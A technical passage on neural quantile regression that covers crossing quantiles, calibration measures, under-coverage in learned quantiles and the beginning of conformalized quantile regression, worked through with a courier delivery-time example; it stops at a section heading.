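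Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, distinguish two causes of crossing. One is estimation error, which shrinks as the data grow. The other is a model too rigid to represent the true quantiles, in which case crossing may remain however much data there is. In an example from *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025), separately fitted quantiles of pupils' test scores cross for pupils with high earlier scores, because the test's maximum score squeezes the quantiles together.

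Estimated quantiles are most likely to cross when the true quantiles are close together relative to the estimation errors. At 10 km, the true 95% and 96% quantiles are 60.0 and 62.2 minutes. Estimates from 400 orders have standard errors of 2.2 and 2.4 minutes, so if each estimate came from its own sample, the two would cross about a quarter of the time.

Joint training makes quantile crossing much rarer. In SQR, f(x, 0.95) and f(x, 0.96) come from the same weights, and only one input changes slightly. If one estimate is 2 minutes too high, the other usually is too, so the errors largely cancel in the gap between them. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz compared separate and joint estimation on simulated data with ten inputs and found far less crossing with joint estimation.

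The loss itself also favours the correct order. One can write the pinball loss as τ(y − q) + max(q − y, 0). Suppose the levels τ₁ < τ₂ have the predictions q₁ > q₂. Swapping the predictions doesn't change the sum of the two "max" terms, and the rest of the total loss falls by

(τ₂ − τ₁)(q₁ − q₂),

whatever the outcome y. But this incentive is weak for neighbouring levels. If the 95% and 96% quantiles cross by a whole minute, swapping them saves only 0.01 minutes of loss. It is also absent for inputs unlike any in the training data. Joint training therefore reduces crossing without ruling it out.

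### Penalties during training

One remedy adds a penalty to the loss whenever neighbouring quantiles are in the wrong order, for example

λ Σ_k max(0, q̂_k(x) − q̂_{k+1}(x)).

*A Novel Smoothed Loss and Penalty Function for Noncrossing Composite Quantile Estimation* (2019) is an early paper that trains deep networks with a penalty for crossing quantiles. The penalty's weight λ needs tuning, because a small value leaves some crossings and a large one can distort the quantiles.

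*A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* uses an augmented Lagrangian, a standard technique that increases the penalty on each violated constraint until it holds. The method is built for linear models, and the paper proposes extending it to networks of the form f(x, τ), with "guaranteed monotonicity". However, training a network this way can only check the order of the quantiles at particular inputs and levels, so they can still cross at a new input.

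### Sorting after prediction

A simpler remedy is to keep the training unchanged and sort the predicted quantiles. In the following example for a 10 km order, the predictions at levels 0.6 and 0.7 have crossed. As alternatives to sorting, the table also shows a running maximum, which replaces each value with the largest so far, and isotonic regression, which finds the closest non-decreasing sequence in squared error, here by averaging the crossed pair.

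| Level | True quantile | Predicted | Sorted | Running maximum | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36.9 | 37 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 39.2 | 44 | 42 | 44 | 43 |
| 0.7 | 42.0 | 42 | 44 | 44 | 43 |
| 0.8 | 46.1 | 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| 0.9 | 53.0 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Root-mean-square error | | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Sorting reduces the error from 2.2 to 1.7 minutes. The running maximum increases the error, because it can only raise predictions and the prediction at level 0.6 was already too high.

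Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that sorting never makes the curve as a whole worse. They call the operation rearrangement and define it through random draws. One picks levels at random, feeds them into the predicted quantile function Q̂, and takes the quantiles Q̂* of the resulting values. On a fine, even grid of levels, this amounts to sorting. For every input and every p from 1 to infinity,

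‖Q̂* − Q‖_p ≤ ‖Q̂ − Q‖_p,

where Q is the true quantile function and the norm measures the size of the error across all levels. With p = 2 it is the root-mean-square error, and with p = ∞ it is the largest error. For p strictly between 1 and infinity, sorting brings a definite improvement whenever Q̂ decreases over some range of levels and Q increases throughout. The result needs no assumptions about how the model was trained or how much data it had.

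The case of two crossed predictions shows why. If q₁ > q₂ but the true quantiles satisfy Q₁ < Q₂, swapping the predictions reduces the sum of squared errors by

2(q₁ − q₂)(Q₂ − Q₁),

which is positive. In the table this is 2 × 2 × 2.9, or about 11.5.

The guarantee applies to the curve as a whole, so sorting can still make the prediction at a single level worse. The prediction at level 0.7 was almost exactly right before sorting and is 2 minutes too high afterwards. A user who needs only that quantile would have been better off without sorting, but could not have known this in advance.

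Chernozhukov and colleagues also show that, in large samples, sorting doesn't change the approximate distribution of the estimates if the unsorted estimates approach a curve that increases with the quantile level. Confidence intervals for the original quantiles therefore remain valid for the sorted ones. If the estimates approach a curve that decreases somewhere, the model is misspecified, and sorting produces a valid distribution that may be the wrong one. The researchers recommend a more flexible model in that case, and they suggest testing for misspecification by checking whether the sorted curve leaves the confidence band around the unsorted one.

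### Networks whose quantiles cannot cross

An output head can also guarantee the order by construction. Huang and colleagues do this with a base value and a series of increments. For K levels, the head outputs one number h(x) for the lowest quantile and K − 1 unrestricted numbers s_j(x). The softplus function, log(1 + eˢ), makes each of these positive, and the quantiles are running totals:

q̂₁(x) = h(x), and q̂_k(x) = h(x) + Σ_{j<k} log(1 + exp(s_j(x))).

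Softplus leaves large values of s almost unchanged, so an output of 6.4 gives an increment of 6.4. An output of −2 gives an increment of 0.13. Huang and colleagues predict the logarithm of survival time, so on the original scale each increment multiplies the predicted survival time by a factor greater than one.

The quantiles stay in order for every input, including those unlike the training data. But the highest quantile is now a sum of all the outputs, so changing one increment shifts every quantile above it. *Deep neural expected shortfall regression with tail-robustness* (2025) adopts a variant by Shen and colleagues that builds the quantiles from a mean and a set of gaps instead of starting at the lowest level. Softplus increments are also never exactly zero, so the head can only approximate quantiles that are equal, as several are when many parcels arrive exactly on time.

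A spline head extends the idea to all levels using a small number of outputs. The network outputs the quantiles at a few levels, with non-negative increments between them, and a rule such as linear interpolation fills in the rest. The quantiles stay in order between the chosen levels too.

When τ is an input, the network must be non-decreasing in τ. This is guaranteed if all weights on the paths from τ to the output are non-negative and all activation functions are non-decreasing. Bahmani (2026), in *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling*, squares unrestricted weights to make them non-negative and proves the result layer by layer. If the values in one layer never fall as the input rises, their sum with non-negative weights never falls either, and a non-decreasing activation preserves this. Bahmani applies the construction to physical quantities such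 as strain, but the same argument holds for τ. The other inputs can enter through a separate, unrestricted branch.

With non-negative weights and ReLU units, the network's output is always convex in τ, so its slope never decreases. The courier's quantile function has this shape, but that of a normal distribution flattens towards the middle before it steepens again, so such a network can't represent its lower half. Activations such as the hyperbolic tangent avoid this problem. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) instead uses a network built from interpolated look-up tables, which can also be made monotone. It stresses that SQR yields a valid distribution only if the quantiles can't cross.

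### How TabICLv2 builds a distribution from 999 quantiles

Besides quantiles, some users need a probability density, a variance, or the chance that a delivery takes more than two hours. TabICLv2, a model trained on synthetic datasets, predicts a fixed grid of 999 quantiles. To make predictions for a new table, it reads the training rows together with the new rows and needs no further training. Qu and colleagues then derive densities, variances and probabilities from the 999 quantiles in four steps.

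First, the software can put the predicted quantiles back in order if they cross. The options are sorting, isotonic regression or no correction. Sorting is the default because it runs very fast on graphics processors and crossings are rare in the model's predictions.

Second, they connect neighbouring quantiles with straight lines, which defines Q(τ) for every level between 0.001 and 0.999.

Third, they add exponential tails beyond the grid. If q_L and q_R are the lowest and highest predicted quantiles, the tails are

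Q(τ) = q_L + β_L ln(τ / 0.001) for τ < 0.001, and

Q(τ) = q_R − β_R ln((1 − τ) / 0.001) for τ > 0.999.

The scale β_R determines how quickly the quantiles grow. The software estimates it as the slope of a straight line fitted to the top 20 quantiles against −ln(1 − τ). It estimates a second scale from the bottom 20 in the same way, using ln τ, and keeps both scales between 0.01 and 100.

This suits the courier's delays, which are exactly exponential. At 10 km, accurate quantiles give β_R = 10 and q_R = 99.1 minutes. The extrapolated 99.99% quantile is 99.1 + 10 × ln 10 = 122.1 minutes, which is correct. The lower tail fits less well because no delivery can take less than 30 minutes. The model would assign just under 0.1% probability to shorter times, nearly all of it within half a minute of that 30-minute limit.

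Fourth, they obtain the density from the slope of the quantile function. Where quantiles are close together, a small change in the target covers a lot of probability, so the density is high. Between two neighbouring levels it is

f(y) = (τ_{i+1} − τ_i) / (q_{i+1} − q_i).

For the courier at 10 km, the quantiles at levels 0.500 and 0.501 are 0.020 minutes apart, which gives the correct density of 0.001 / 0.020 = 0.05 per minute. Inverting Q gives the cumulative distribution function, and from it the probability of exceeding any limit. Since Q consists of straight lines and logarithms, the mean, the variance and the CRPS also have exact formulas. When the user wants only one number, TabICLv2 averages the 999 quantiles. For the courier this gives 39.97 minutes, 2 seconds below the true mean.

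Qu and colleagues tested the construction on four simulated datasets with known distributions. One had constant noise, one had noise that varied with the input, one had a sudden jump, and one included occasional large errors. In their plots, the predicted densities and distribution functions follow the true ones closely.

### What the conversion loses

The estimated density is much less reliable than the quantiles. Suppose the courier's predicted quantile at level 0.501 is 0.01 minutes too high, which no user of a prediction interval would notice. The gap below it grows from 0.02 to 0.03 minutes and the gap above it shrinks to 0.01, so the estimated density falls from 0.05 to 0.033 below the quantile and rises to 0.1 above it. If two quantiles are equal, the formula divides by zero. Isotonic regression creates such ties whenever it corrects a crossing, while sorting produces them only if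 the predictions were already equal.

Wider steps reduce both noise and detail. Between levels 0.50 and 0.55, the courier's quantiles are about a minute apart, so the same error of 0.01 minutes changes the density by only 1%. But even with perfect quantiles, the density is constant within each step, so it can't show finer structure.

Sorting the predicted values may also lose information. Qu and colleagues note that it can separate a value from the quantile level it was trained for, which may distort the shape of the distribution.

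The method assumes exponential tails, although quantile regression was meant to avoid such assumptions. Exponential tails are suitable when extreme values are no more common than in an exponential distribution. Very large values are much more common for a target that exceeds y with probability 1/y² for y above 1. Its 99.9% quantile is 31.6 and its 99.99% quantile is 100, but the fitting rule would place the 99.99% quantile at about 48.5, even given perfectly accurate quantiles up to 99.9%. The simulated tests don't cover this case. The dataset with occasional large errors combines two normal distributions, so its tails eventually fall faster than exponential ones.

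Finally, the network predicts the distribution of only one target at a time. A firm might want to know the chance that a trip is both late and over its fuel budget, which the separate distributions of time and fuel don't determine. One workaround is to predict the first target, sample a value, and add it to the inputs when predicting the second. Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?*, tested whether predicting the two targets in either order gives the same joint distribution, as it should. For TabICLv2, the two joint distributions differed on all seven regression datasets, by an average total variation distance of between 0.16 and 0.48. A distance of 0.16 means that the two orders assign probabilities 16 percentage points apart to some event. Models that output bins instead of quantiles also gave different joint distributions,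 so the quantile head isn't the cause.

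## Coverage: how it is measured and why learned quantiles fall short

A network can predict its quantiles in the right order and still output intervals that contain too few new targets. This shortfall, known as under-coverage, is common when a network is flexible enough to fit the noise in its training data. Several popular scores hide it because they combine calibration with accuracy and sharpness.

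### Measures of calibration and width

Suppose a model outputs the interval from lᵢ to uᵢ for each of m test examples that played no part in training. Its coverage and mean width are

coverage = (1/m) Σᵢ 1{lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ}, and mean width = (1/m) Σᵢ (uᵢ − lᵢ).

Measured coverage varies from one test set to another. With 400 test examples, the coverage of a correct 90% interval has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so measured coverage of 88% is only weak evidence of a fault.

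Errors at the two ends of an interval can also cancel. An interval from the true 2% quantile to the true 92% quantile contains 90% of deliveries, but 8% arrive after its upper end when only 5% should. The probabilistic calibration error (PCE) therefore checks each quantile level separately:

PCE = (1/K) Σ_k |p̂(τ_k) − τ_k|,

where p̂(τ) is the share of test targets at or below the predicted τ-quantile. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and treat a PCE below 0.05 as good. Random fluctuation alone makes the PCE positive. With 100 test examples, even perfect quantiles have an average PCE of about 0.03.

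The PCE doesn't show whether intervals are too narrow or too wide. For that, Adler and colleagues define the centred calibration error (CCE), which keeps the sign:

CCE = (1/|S|) Σ_s (s − coverage of the interval with stated probability s).

The CCE is averaged over intervals with stated probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. A positive CCE means that the intervals contain too few targets, so the model is overconfident.

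Many evaluations of forecasting models report the weighted quantile loss (WQL) instead:

WQL = Σᵢ Σ_τ 2ℓ_τ(yᵢ, q̂_τ(xᵢ)) / Σᵢ |yᵢ|.

Summing the pinball loss over quantile levels and dividing by the sum of the targets' absolute values makes scores comparable across datasets with different units. With many evenly spaced levels, the result is proportional to the average CRPS.

The following table shows how the measures respond to simple faults. The target has a standard normal distribution, and each forecast is also a normal distribution.

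| Forecast | PCE | CCE | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Standard deviation twice too large | 0.11 | −0.25 | 0.66 |
| Standard deviation half the true value | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Centre half a standard deviation too high | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.63 |

The forecast that is too wide and the one that is too narrow have nearly the same PCE but different CCEs. The CCE barely detects the error in the shifted forecast, because each interval gains on one side most of the coverage it loses on the other.

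### A calibrated forecast can ignore its inputs

The calibration measures above don't show whether a forecast uses its inputs. If half of the courier's orders come from 2 km away and half from 10 km, and every customer gets the quantiles of all orders pooled, the PCE and the CCE are both zero. But nearly all 2 km orders arrive before the pooled median of 30 minutes and nearly all 10 km orders arrive after it, so the stated 50% chance of arriving within 30 minutes is actually about 100% for the 2 km orders and 0% for the 10 km orders. The CRPS does reveal the problem, because it is 9.5 minutes for the pooled forecast and 3.0 for the true quantiles.

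Stricter definitions of calibration address this. *Beyond Pinball Loss* (Chung, Char and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes average calibration, which the PCE measures, from group calibration, which must hold within each of several chosen groups of inputs. Adversarial group calibration must hold within every group that has positive probability. Individual calibration must hold at every input, so only the true conditional quantiles satisfy it. No one can confirm it from a finite dataset without further assumptions.

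Chung and colleagues approximate adversarial group calibration by drawing 20 random groups of each size from the test set and recording the largest calibration error among them. But random groups resemble the whole test set. For the pooled courier forecast, the errors in such groups would follow exactly the same distribution as for the true quantiles, so the test could not distinguish the two. Choosing groups by distance would reveal the difference.

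Another option, which *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) applies to forecasting models, is to condition on the model's own output:

P(Y ≤ q̂_τ(X) | q̂_τ(X)) = τ.

Among all orders with a predicted 90% quantile of about 46 minutes, 90% should arrive within 46 minutes. This test detects the model that always outputs a 16.1-minute window, because nearly 100% of orders arrive in time when the window ends at 22 minutes, but only 80% do when it ends at 46. The pooled forecast still passes because it predicts the same quantiles for every order, so grouping orders by predicted quantile puts them all in one group. A calibration measure should therefore be paired with a measure of sharpness or a proper score such as the CRPS.

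### How the pinball loss trades calibration for sharpness

Chung and colleagues object that the pinball loss balances calibration and sharpness arbitrarily. They follow Gneiting and Raftery's principle that a forecast should be as sharp as possible subject to being calibrated. They argue that minimising the pinball loss with a very flexible model can heavily favour sharpness over calibration.

If a model's quantiles are perfectly calibrated on a finite dataset, some other model has a lower pinball loss on the same data but worse calibration. The proof changes a single prediction. Suppose 360 of 400 orders arrive within their predicted 90% quantiles, and one of the 40 late orders took 70 minutes against a prediction of 53. It contributes 0.9 × 17 = 15.3 to the loss. Raising this order's prediction to 71 minutes cuts its contribution to 0.1, but now 361 of the 400 orders, slightly more than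 90%, arrive within their predicted quantiles.

The same change reduces the training loss for the other late orders, as does lowering the prediction for each punctual order to just above its actual time. A network that did all this would have memorised the delays in its training data, which don't help predict the next order. The proof requires a model that can change one prediction without affecting the rest, as a large network nearly can. It also concerns the loss on a finite dataset. The true quantiles still minimise the expected loss, so the result describes overfitting and is consistent with the pinball loss being proper.

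Chung and colleagues also trained SQR on data with a known noise level, which they created by adding uniform noise to a smooth function of the inputs in a housing dataset. As training went on, the pinball loss on test data kept falling while calibration on the same data got worse. When the validation loss reached its minimum, the predicted distributions were narrower than the true noise. The loss probably kept falling because the network was still improving its estimate of the centre, which lowered the loss by more than the narrow spread raised it. In the table of simple faults, halving the standard deviation raises the expected CRPS by only 8%, compared with 16% for doubling it.

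### Alternative training objectives

Chung and colleagues propose four changes to training.

The model-agnostic method MAQR avoids the pinball loss. It first trains a network to predict the mean and computes the residuals, which are the targets minus these predictions. For each training example, it then computes quantiles of the residuals of nearby examples, typically 10 to 50 of them. A second network learns to predict these quantiles from the input and the quantile level. The method relies on similar inputs having similar target distributions, and it becomes computationally demanding and unreliable when the input has many dimensions.

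The combined calibration loss has a separate term for each goal:

(1 − λ) × calibration term + λ × sharpness term.

If too few targets fall below a predicted quantile, the calibration term is the total distance from the prediction to the targets above it, divided by the number of examples. Minimising this term pushes the prediction up. If too many targets fall below, the term uses the distances to those targets instead and pushes the prediction down. The term is zero when the share of targets below the prediction is exactly right. The sharpness term is the width of the interval, and it applies only when the interval covers more than it should. The user chooses λ.

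The third objective is the interval score, the sum of the pinball losses at an interval's two ends, here multiplied by 2/α and averaged over random values of α. Training with it is therefore the same as training with a pinball loss weighted by 1/min(τ, 1 − τ) at each level τ, which gives the 95% quantile ten times the weight of the median.

The last change, group batching, works with any of these losses. It sorts the training examples by one input, forms batches from neighbouring examples instead of drawing every batch at random, and then repeats this with the next input. Each batch contains similar cases, so the network must calibrate its predictions within groups.

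The table gives the PCE over 99 levels, in percentage points, on eight standard datasets. The last column gives the estimated average PCE of perfect quantiles for a test set of the same size.

| Dataset | SQR | Combined loss | Interval score | MAQR | Perfect quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.0 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| Concrete | 9.3 | 5.6 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Energy | 9.8 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
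| Kin8nm | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Naval | 9.7 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Power | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Wine | 4.2 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Yacht | 9.4 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 5.6 |

SQR was the worst calibrated of the four methods on seven of the eight datasets, and it tied for second best on the other, Wine. On Concrete, its 95% intervals were less than half as wide as those of the other three methods. On several datasets, MAQR's calibration was close to the best that sampling error allows.

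MAQR also had a lower pinball loss on test data than SQR on seven of the eight datasets, even though SQR trains directly on that loss. If the pinball loss itself had favoured SQR's narrow intervals, SQR should have had the lower test loss. These results fit overfitting better than a fault in the loss. Networks trained with the interval score, which is a reweighted pinball loss, support the same conclusion because they were better calibrated than SQR on seven datasets. Those networks used group batching, but that doesn't explain their lead. Group batching also improved SQR's calibration on seven datasets, and the interval-score networks were still better calibrated on seven.

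Chung and colleagues found a different pattern in a larger test, where they predicted ten properties of the plasma in a fusion reactor from 468 inputs, with 100,000 training examples. SQR had the lowest pinball loss on all ten, but the combined loss gave a lower calibration error on eight. SQR's calibration errors ranged from 3.1 to 5.8 points. On those eight properties, a user had to choose between a better overall score and better calibration.

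### A case where the weighted quantile loss misleads

Adler and colleagues found a clear example of how a proper score differs from a calibration measure when they forecast the blood glucose of 16 people from sensor readings taken every five minutes. Their models included ARIMA, a classical statistical method, and TiRex, a large pretrained network with a quantile head.

| Measure | ARIMA | TiRex |
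|---|---|---|
| WQL | 56.26 | 56.56 |
| PCE | 0.141 | 0.031 |
| CCE | −0.280 | −0.027 |
| Interval width relative to the spread of the data | 1.97 | 0.91 |
| Scaled error of the median forecast | 5.96 | 5.84 |

ARIMA had the lowest WQL of the seven models but the highest PCE. Its intervals were about twice as wide as those of TiRex, and their coverage was on average 28 percentage points too high. Ranking the models' calibration by WQL would therefore put the worst calibrated model first.

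The two WQL values differ by only 0.5%, which is effectively a tie. That is fair as a comparison of overall forecast quality, but it hides a large difference in how far users can trust the stated probabilities. Adler and colleagues explain the result by the close link between the WQL and the accuracy of the median forecast. Across the individual time series in a dataset, the two often rise and fall together, while the PCE has no such link to median accuracy.

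### Under-coverage in linear quantile regression

Even with a correct model and more data than parameters, learned quantiles tend to cover too little. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, proved this for linear quantile regression. In their setting, the target is a linear function of d normally distributed features plus independent noise, and the model learns a linear quantile from n examples. For a level α above 0.5 and a small ratio d/n, its coverage is approximately

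α − (α − ½) d/n.

With ten examples per feature, a 90% quantile covers about 0.90 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.86 of new targets. The formula holds when the numbers of features and examples are both large, and doesn't depend on the shape of the noise. Simulations with 100 features matched it closely.

The bias doubles for a prediction interval because both ends move inwards. At d/n = 0.1, about 90.5% of targets fall below the predicted 95% quantile and about 9.5% fall below the predicted 5% quantile. The 90% interval therefore covers only about 81% of targets.

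The bias is easy to see in datasets of ordinary size, although it disappears in classical theory, which keeps d fixed while n grows, so that d/n goes to zero. *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025) reports simulations that estimate 90% quantiles from 300 examples. The shortfall was visible with 15 features. With 90 features, more than 20% of new targets exceeded the predicted quantile instead of 10%; the formula gives 22%.

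### Why estimation errors do not cancel

An estimated upper quantile is too high for some inputs and too low for others. Even when these errors average to zero, they lower coverage, because more targets lie just below the true quantile than just above it. Suppose the noise is standard normal, so the true 95% quantile is 1.645. Coverage is 98.4% where the estimate is 0.5 too high and 87.4% where it is 0.5 too low. If the two errors are equally common, average coverage is 92.9%.

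The size of the effect follows from the variance formula for sample quantiles. Let f be the density of the noise at the true quantile and f′ its slope there. With d independent features of variance one, the average squared error due to the coefficients is approximately

r² = (d/n) × α(1 − α)/f².

This changes the coverage by ½f′r², which is negative wherever the density is falling. The model also has to estimate an intercept, and Bai and colleagues show that its error changes the coverage by about

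−½f′r² − (α − ½) d/n.

The terms with f′ cancel in the sum, so it does not depend on the shape of the noise. For normal noise, α = 0.9 and d/n = 0.1, errors in the coefficients account for 3.3 of the 4 percentage points of lost coverage, and error in the intercept accounts for the other 0.7. With other kinds of noise, error in the intercept can raise coverage, but never by enough to offset the loss from the coefficients.

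Bai and colleagues also prove that errors in the coefficients reduce coverage in a broader setting, where the noise may vary with the inputs. They assume a symmetric distribution of inputs, noise with a single central peak, a linear true quantile and a quantile level above 0.75. Coverage then falls short by at least a constant times the squared error in the coefficients, however the coefficients were estimated.

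### Neural networks cover even less

The theory covers linear models, so Bai and colleagues tested networks on six real datasets. They trained each model to predict the 90% quantile. Two of the networks had two hidden layers, one with 64 units per layer and the other with 512. A third had 512 units per layer but kept its random initial weights in every layer except the last. The table shows the percentage of test targets at or below the predicted quantile.

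| Dataset | Training examples | Linear | 64 units | 512 units | 512 units, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime in communities | 1,599 | 88.6 | 76.5 | 63.1 | 87.9 |
| Bike sharing | 8,708 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| School achievement | 1,728 | 89.5 | 83.1 | 69.7 | 88.1 |
| Medical spending 19 | 12,628 | 90.1 | 85.5 | 78.6 | 89.0 |
| Medical spending 20 | 14,032 | 90.1 | 86.5 | 80.8 | 89.6 |
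| Medical spending 21 | 12,524 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 73.1 | 89.2 |

The wider network covered fewer targets on every dataset, from 63% on the crime data to 88% on the bike data. The pattern was the same at other quantile levels. On the crime data, the wider network's 80% quantile covered 56% of targets and its 95% quantile covered 74%.

The last column shows that width alone isn't the cause. A network that trains only its last layer has as many units but much less freedom to fit each example, and its coverage stayed within about two points of the target. For 512 trained weights and 1,599 examples (d/n = 0.32), the linear formula gives 77%, but the measured coverage was 87.9%. One possible reason for the gap is that gradient descent had not fully minimised the training loss.

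The number of weights per example doesn't reliably predict coverage either. The wide network covered 88% on the bike data, with about 31 weights per example, but 79% on the first set of medical data, with about 27. Medical spending may be harder to predict, which would leave more noise to memorise.

Bai and colleagues also analyzed the extreme case of a linear model with many more features than examples. If the noise is symmetric, gradient descent ends at a function that passes through every training target. The pinball loss is then zero at every level, so the model learns the same function whether it trains for the 50% quantile or the 95% quantile. About half of all new targets fall below that function, so its coverage is close to 50% at every level. A prediction interval between two such quantiles would have no width. The wide network's 63% coverage on the crime data was more than halfway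 from 90% to this limit.

### Why large pretrained forecasters do better

Large networks do not always under-cover. Adler and colleagues tested five pretrained forecasting models, all with quantile heads: Chronos-Bolt, Moirai 2.0, TimesFM, TiRex and YingLong. They used the models without further training to forecast 64 steps ahead on six datasets. On hourly counts of online reviews, all five had a PCE between 0.012 and 0.015. N-BEATS, a smaller network trained on that dataset, had a PCE of 0.061, and ARIMA had 0.176. The pretrained models' PCE stayed below 0.08 on every dataset except monthly patent counts. Their CCE was sometimes slightly positive and sometimes slightly negative, so they were not overconfident as a group.

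Adler and colleagues suggest that these models are well calibrated because, unlike most models for text and images, they train on a loss that rewards calibration. The loss can't explain why their calibration differs from that of the networks of Bai and colleagues, which also trained on the pinball loss. Calibration was about as good when Adler and colleagues replaced the quantile head with a flexible parametric head, so the quantile head isn't essential for good calibration.

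The amount of training data is a more plausible explanation. A pretrained forecaster learns from very many time series, so it has less opportunity to memorise the noise in any one of them. Its average loss on the training data is then close to the expected loss, which the true quantiles minimise. The crime network, by contrast, had about 315,000 weights and was trained on the same 1,599 examples 1,500 times.

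N-BEATS doesn't fully fit this account. It was trained on only about 700 time steps per series, and the pinball loss gave better results than a normal distribution did, yet it was underconfident on five of the six datasets. A small training set doesn't always produce narrow intervals, so architecture and training settings must also matter. Nobody in these studies trained the same network on steadily larger datasets while tracking its coverage, which would test the effect of dataset size more directly.

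The difference may also come partly from what the researchers measured. Adler and colleagues looked at levels from 0.1 to 0.9, so their results don't cover 95% or 99% intervals. They also pooled all 64 forecast steps. If a 90% quantile covers 95% of targets at early steps and 85% at later ones, the pooled error is zero. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* proves that the pooled PCE is at most the average of the PCEs at the separate steps, and that this average is at most the error conditional on the predicted quantile. In its tests of a broad set of pretrained models, the pooled PCE was often much lower than the conditional error. But the choice of levels can't explain the whole difference, because the coverage of Bai and colleagues' wide network also fell far short at the 80% level.

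All five pretrained models were overconfident on the patent data, with a PCE between 0.15 and 0.26. Some also became overconfident when Adler and colleagues asked for 256 steps, more than those models could predict at once. To forecast that far, such a model must add its own forecasts to the input. If it adds only the median, it treats that forecast as an observation, so the later intervals leave out the forecast's uncertainty. Feeding back many random samples from the predicted distribution worked better than feeding back a few fixed quantiles, which often left a CCE above 0.15 when the model predicted only 16 or 32 steps at a time. TiRex and YingLong can forecast all 256 steps without this feedback, and they showed no significant overconfidence at that length.

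### Early stopping and regularisation

If under-coverage comes from fitting noise, standard methods for preventing overfitting should help. One is early stopping, which ends training when the loss on a validation set stops falling. Bai and colleagues describe no early stopping or weight penalty in their experiments, so their results may overstate the problem for a carefully trained network.

But early stopping doesn't fully solve the problem. Chung and colleagues stopped training once the validation loss had not improved for 200 passes over the data, then restored the best version of the network. SQR still had calibration errors of 9 to 10 points on five of the eight datasets. As in their experiment with known noise, the pinball loss can keep improving after calibration starts to worsen. A developer can detect this by tracking both coverage and loss on the validation set.

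Regularisation restricts how closely a network can fit the data. Chung and colleagues tried dropout and two penalties on the size of the weights, each at 40 strengths. The best calibrated of these methods improved SQR on only three datasets. The error fell from 2.6 to 1.0 points on Power, but it rose from 9.0 to 11.6 on Boston and from 9.4 to 12.3 on Yacht. The test sets for Boston and Yacht are small, so these increases are uncertain, but there is no sign of a general improvement.

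Chung and colleagues offer an explanation specific to networks that take τ as an input. Regularisation makes the function f(x, τ) smoother in τ as well as in x, so the predicted values change less between τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.95 and the interval gets narrower. Penalising only the part of the network before τ enters might avoid this, but they did not test it.

For linear models, Gibbs and colleagues found a more dependable method, which is to change the quantile level used in training. Setting the coverage formula equal to the desired α and solving for the training level gives

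α′ = (α − ½d/n) / (1 − d/n).

For 90% coverage at d/n = 0.1, the required training level is 94.4%. Because such a formula assumes a particular kind of data, Gibbs and colleagues instead choose the level by leave-one-out validation, which predicts each training example from a model fitted to all the others. A mathematical shortcut gives all n results with about as much computation as a single fit. Unlike a conformal correction with a separate calibration set, this method uses every example in the fit.

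In their simulations, adjusting the level restored the correct coverage up to a d/n of about 0.1. Beyond that, even a level close to 1 left the coverage too low, so they added a penalty on the squared coefficients and tuned it together with the level. The penalty could also restore coverage on its own, but it had to be so strong that it made the coefficients less accurate. The shortcut works for linear models, but for a neural network, leave-one-out validation would require retraining the network for every example.

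## Correcting the intervals with held-out data

A developer can measure the under-coverage of learned intervals on examples held out from training, then move the ends of every interval to correct it. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) develops this idea into a method, CQR, that guarantees marginal coverage for any quantile model and any number of examples. CQR combines quantile prediction with conformal prediction, an older family of methods that turn a model's past errors into intervals.

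### The algorithm

For intervals with a stated probability of 1 − α, CQR has five steps:

1. Split the data at random into a training set and a calibration set of n examples.
2. Use the training set to fit a lower quantile l(x) and an upper quantile u(x), at levels such as α/2 and 1 − α/2.
3. Give each calibration example the score Eᵢ = max(l(xᵢ) − yᵢ, yᵢ − u(xᵢ)).
4. Sort the scores and let c be the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
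5. For a new input x, output the interval from l(x) − c to u(x) + c.

The score is the distance from the target to the nearer end of the interval, taken as positive if the target lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside.

Suppose the courier's network is meant to predict the 5% and 95% quantiles, but its outputs are really the 10% and 90% quantiles. Its intervals then cover only 80% of deliveries at every distance. The firm holds out 99 orders, half of them (give or take one) from 2 km away and the rest from 10 km. Here are five of them, with times in minutes:

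| Distance | Predicted interval | Actual time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 31.1 to 53.0 | 40.0 | −8.9 |
| 2 km | 6.2 to 10.6 | 7.0 | −0.8 |
| 10 km | 31.1 to 53.0 | 30.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 km | 6.2 to 10.6 | 12.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 km | 31.1 to 53.0 | 66.0 | 13.0 |

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is the 0.7 in the third row, every interval grows by 0.7 minutes at each end. The interval for a 10 km order becomes 30.4 to 53.7 minutes. If the network's intervals had been too wide, the 90th smallest score would have been negative and the intervals would have shrunk.

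### Why the average coverage is right

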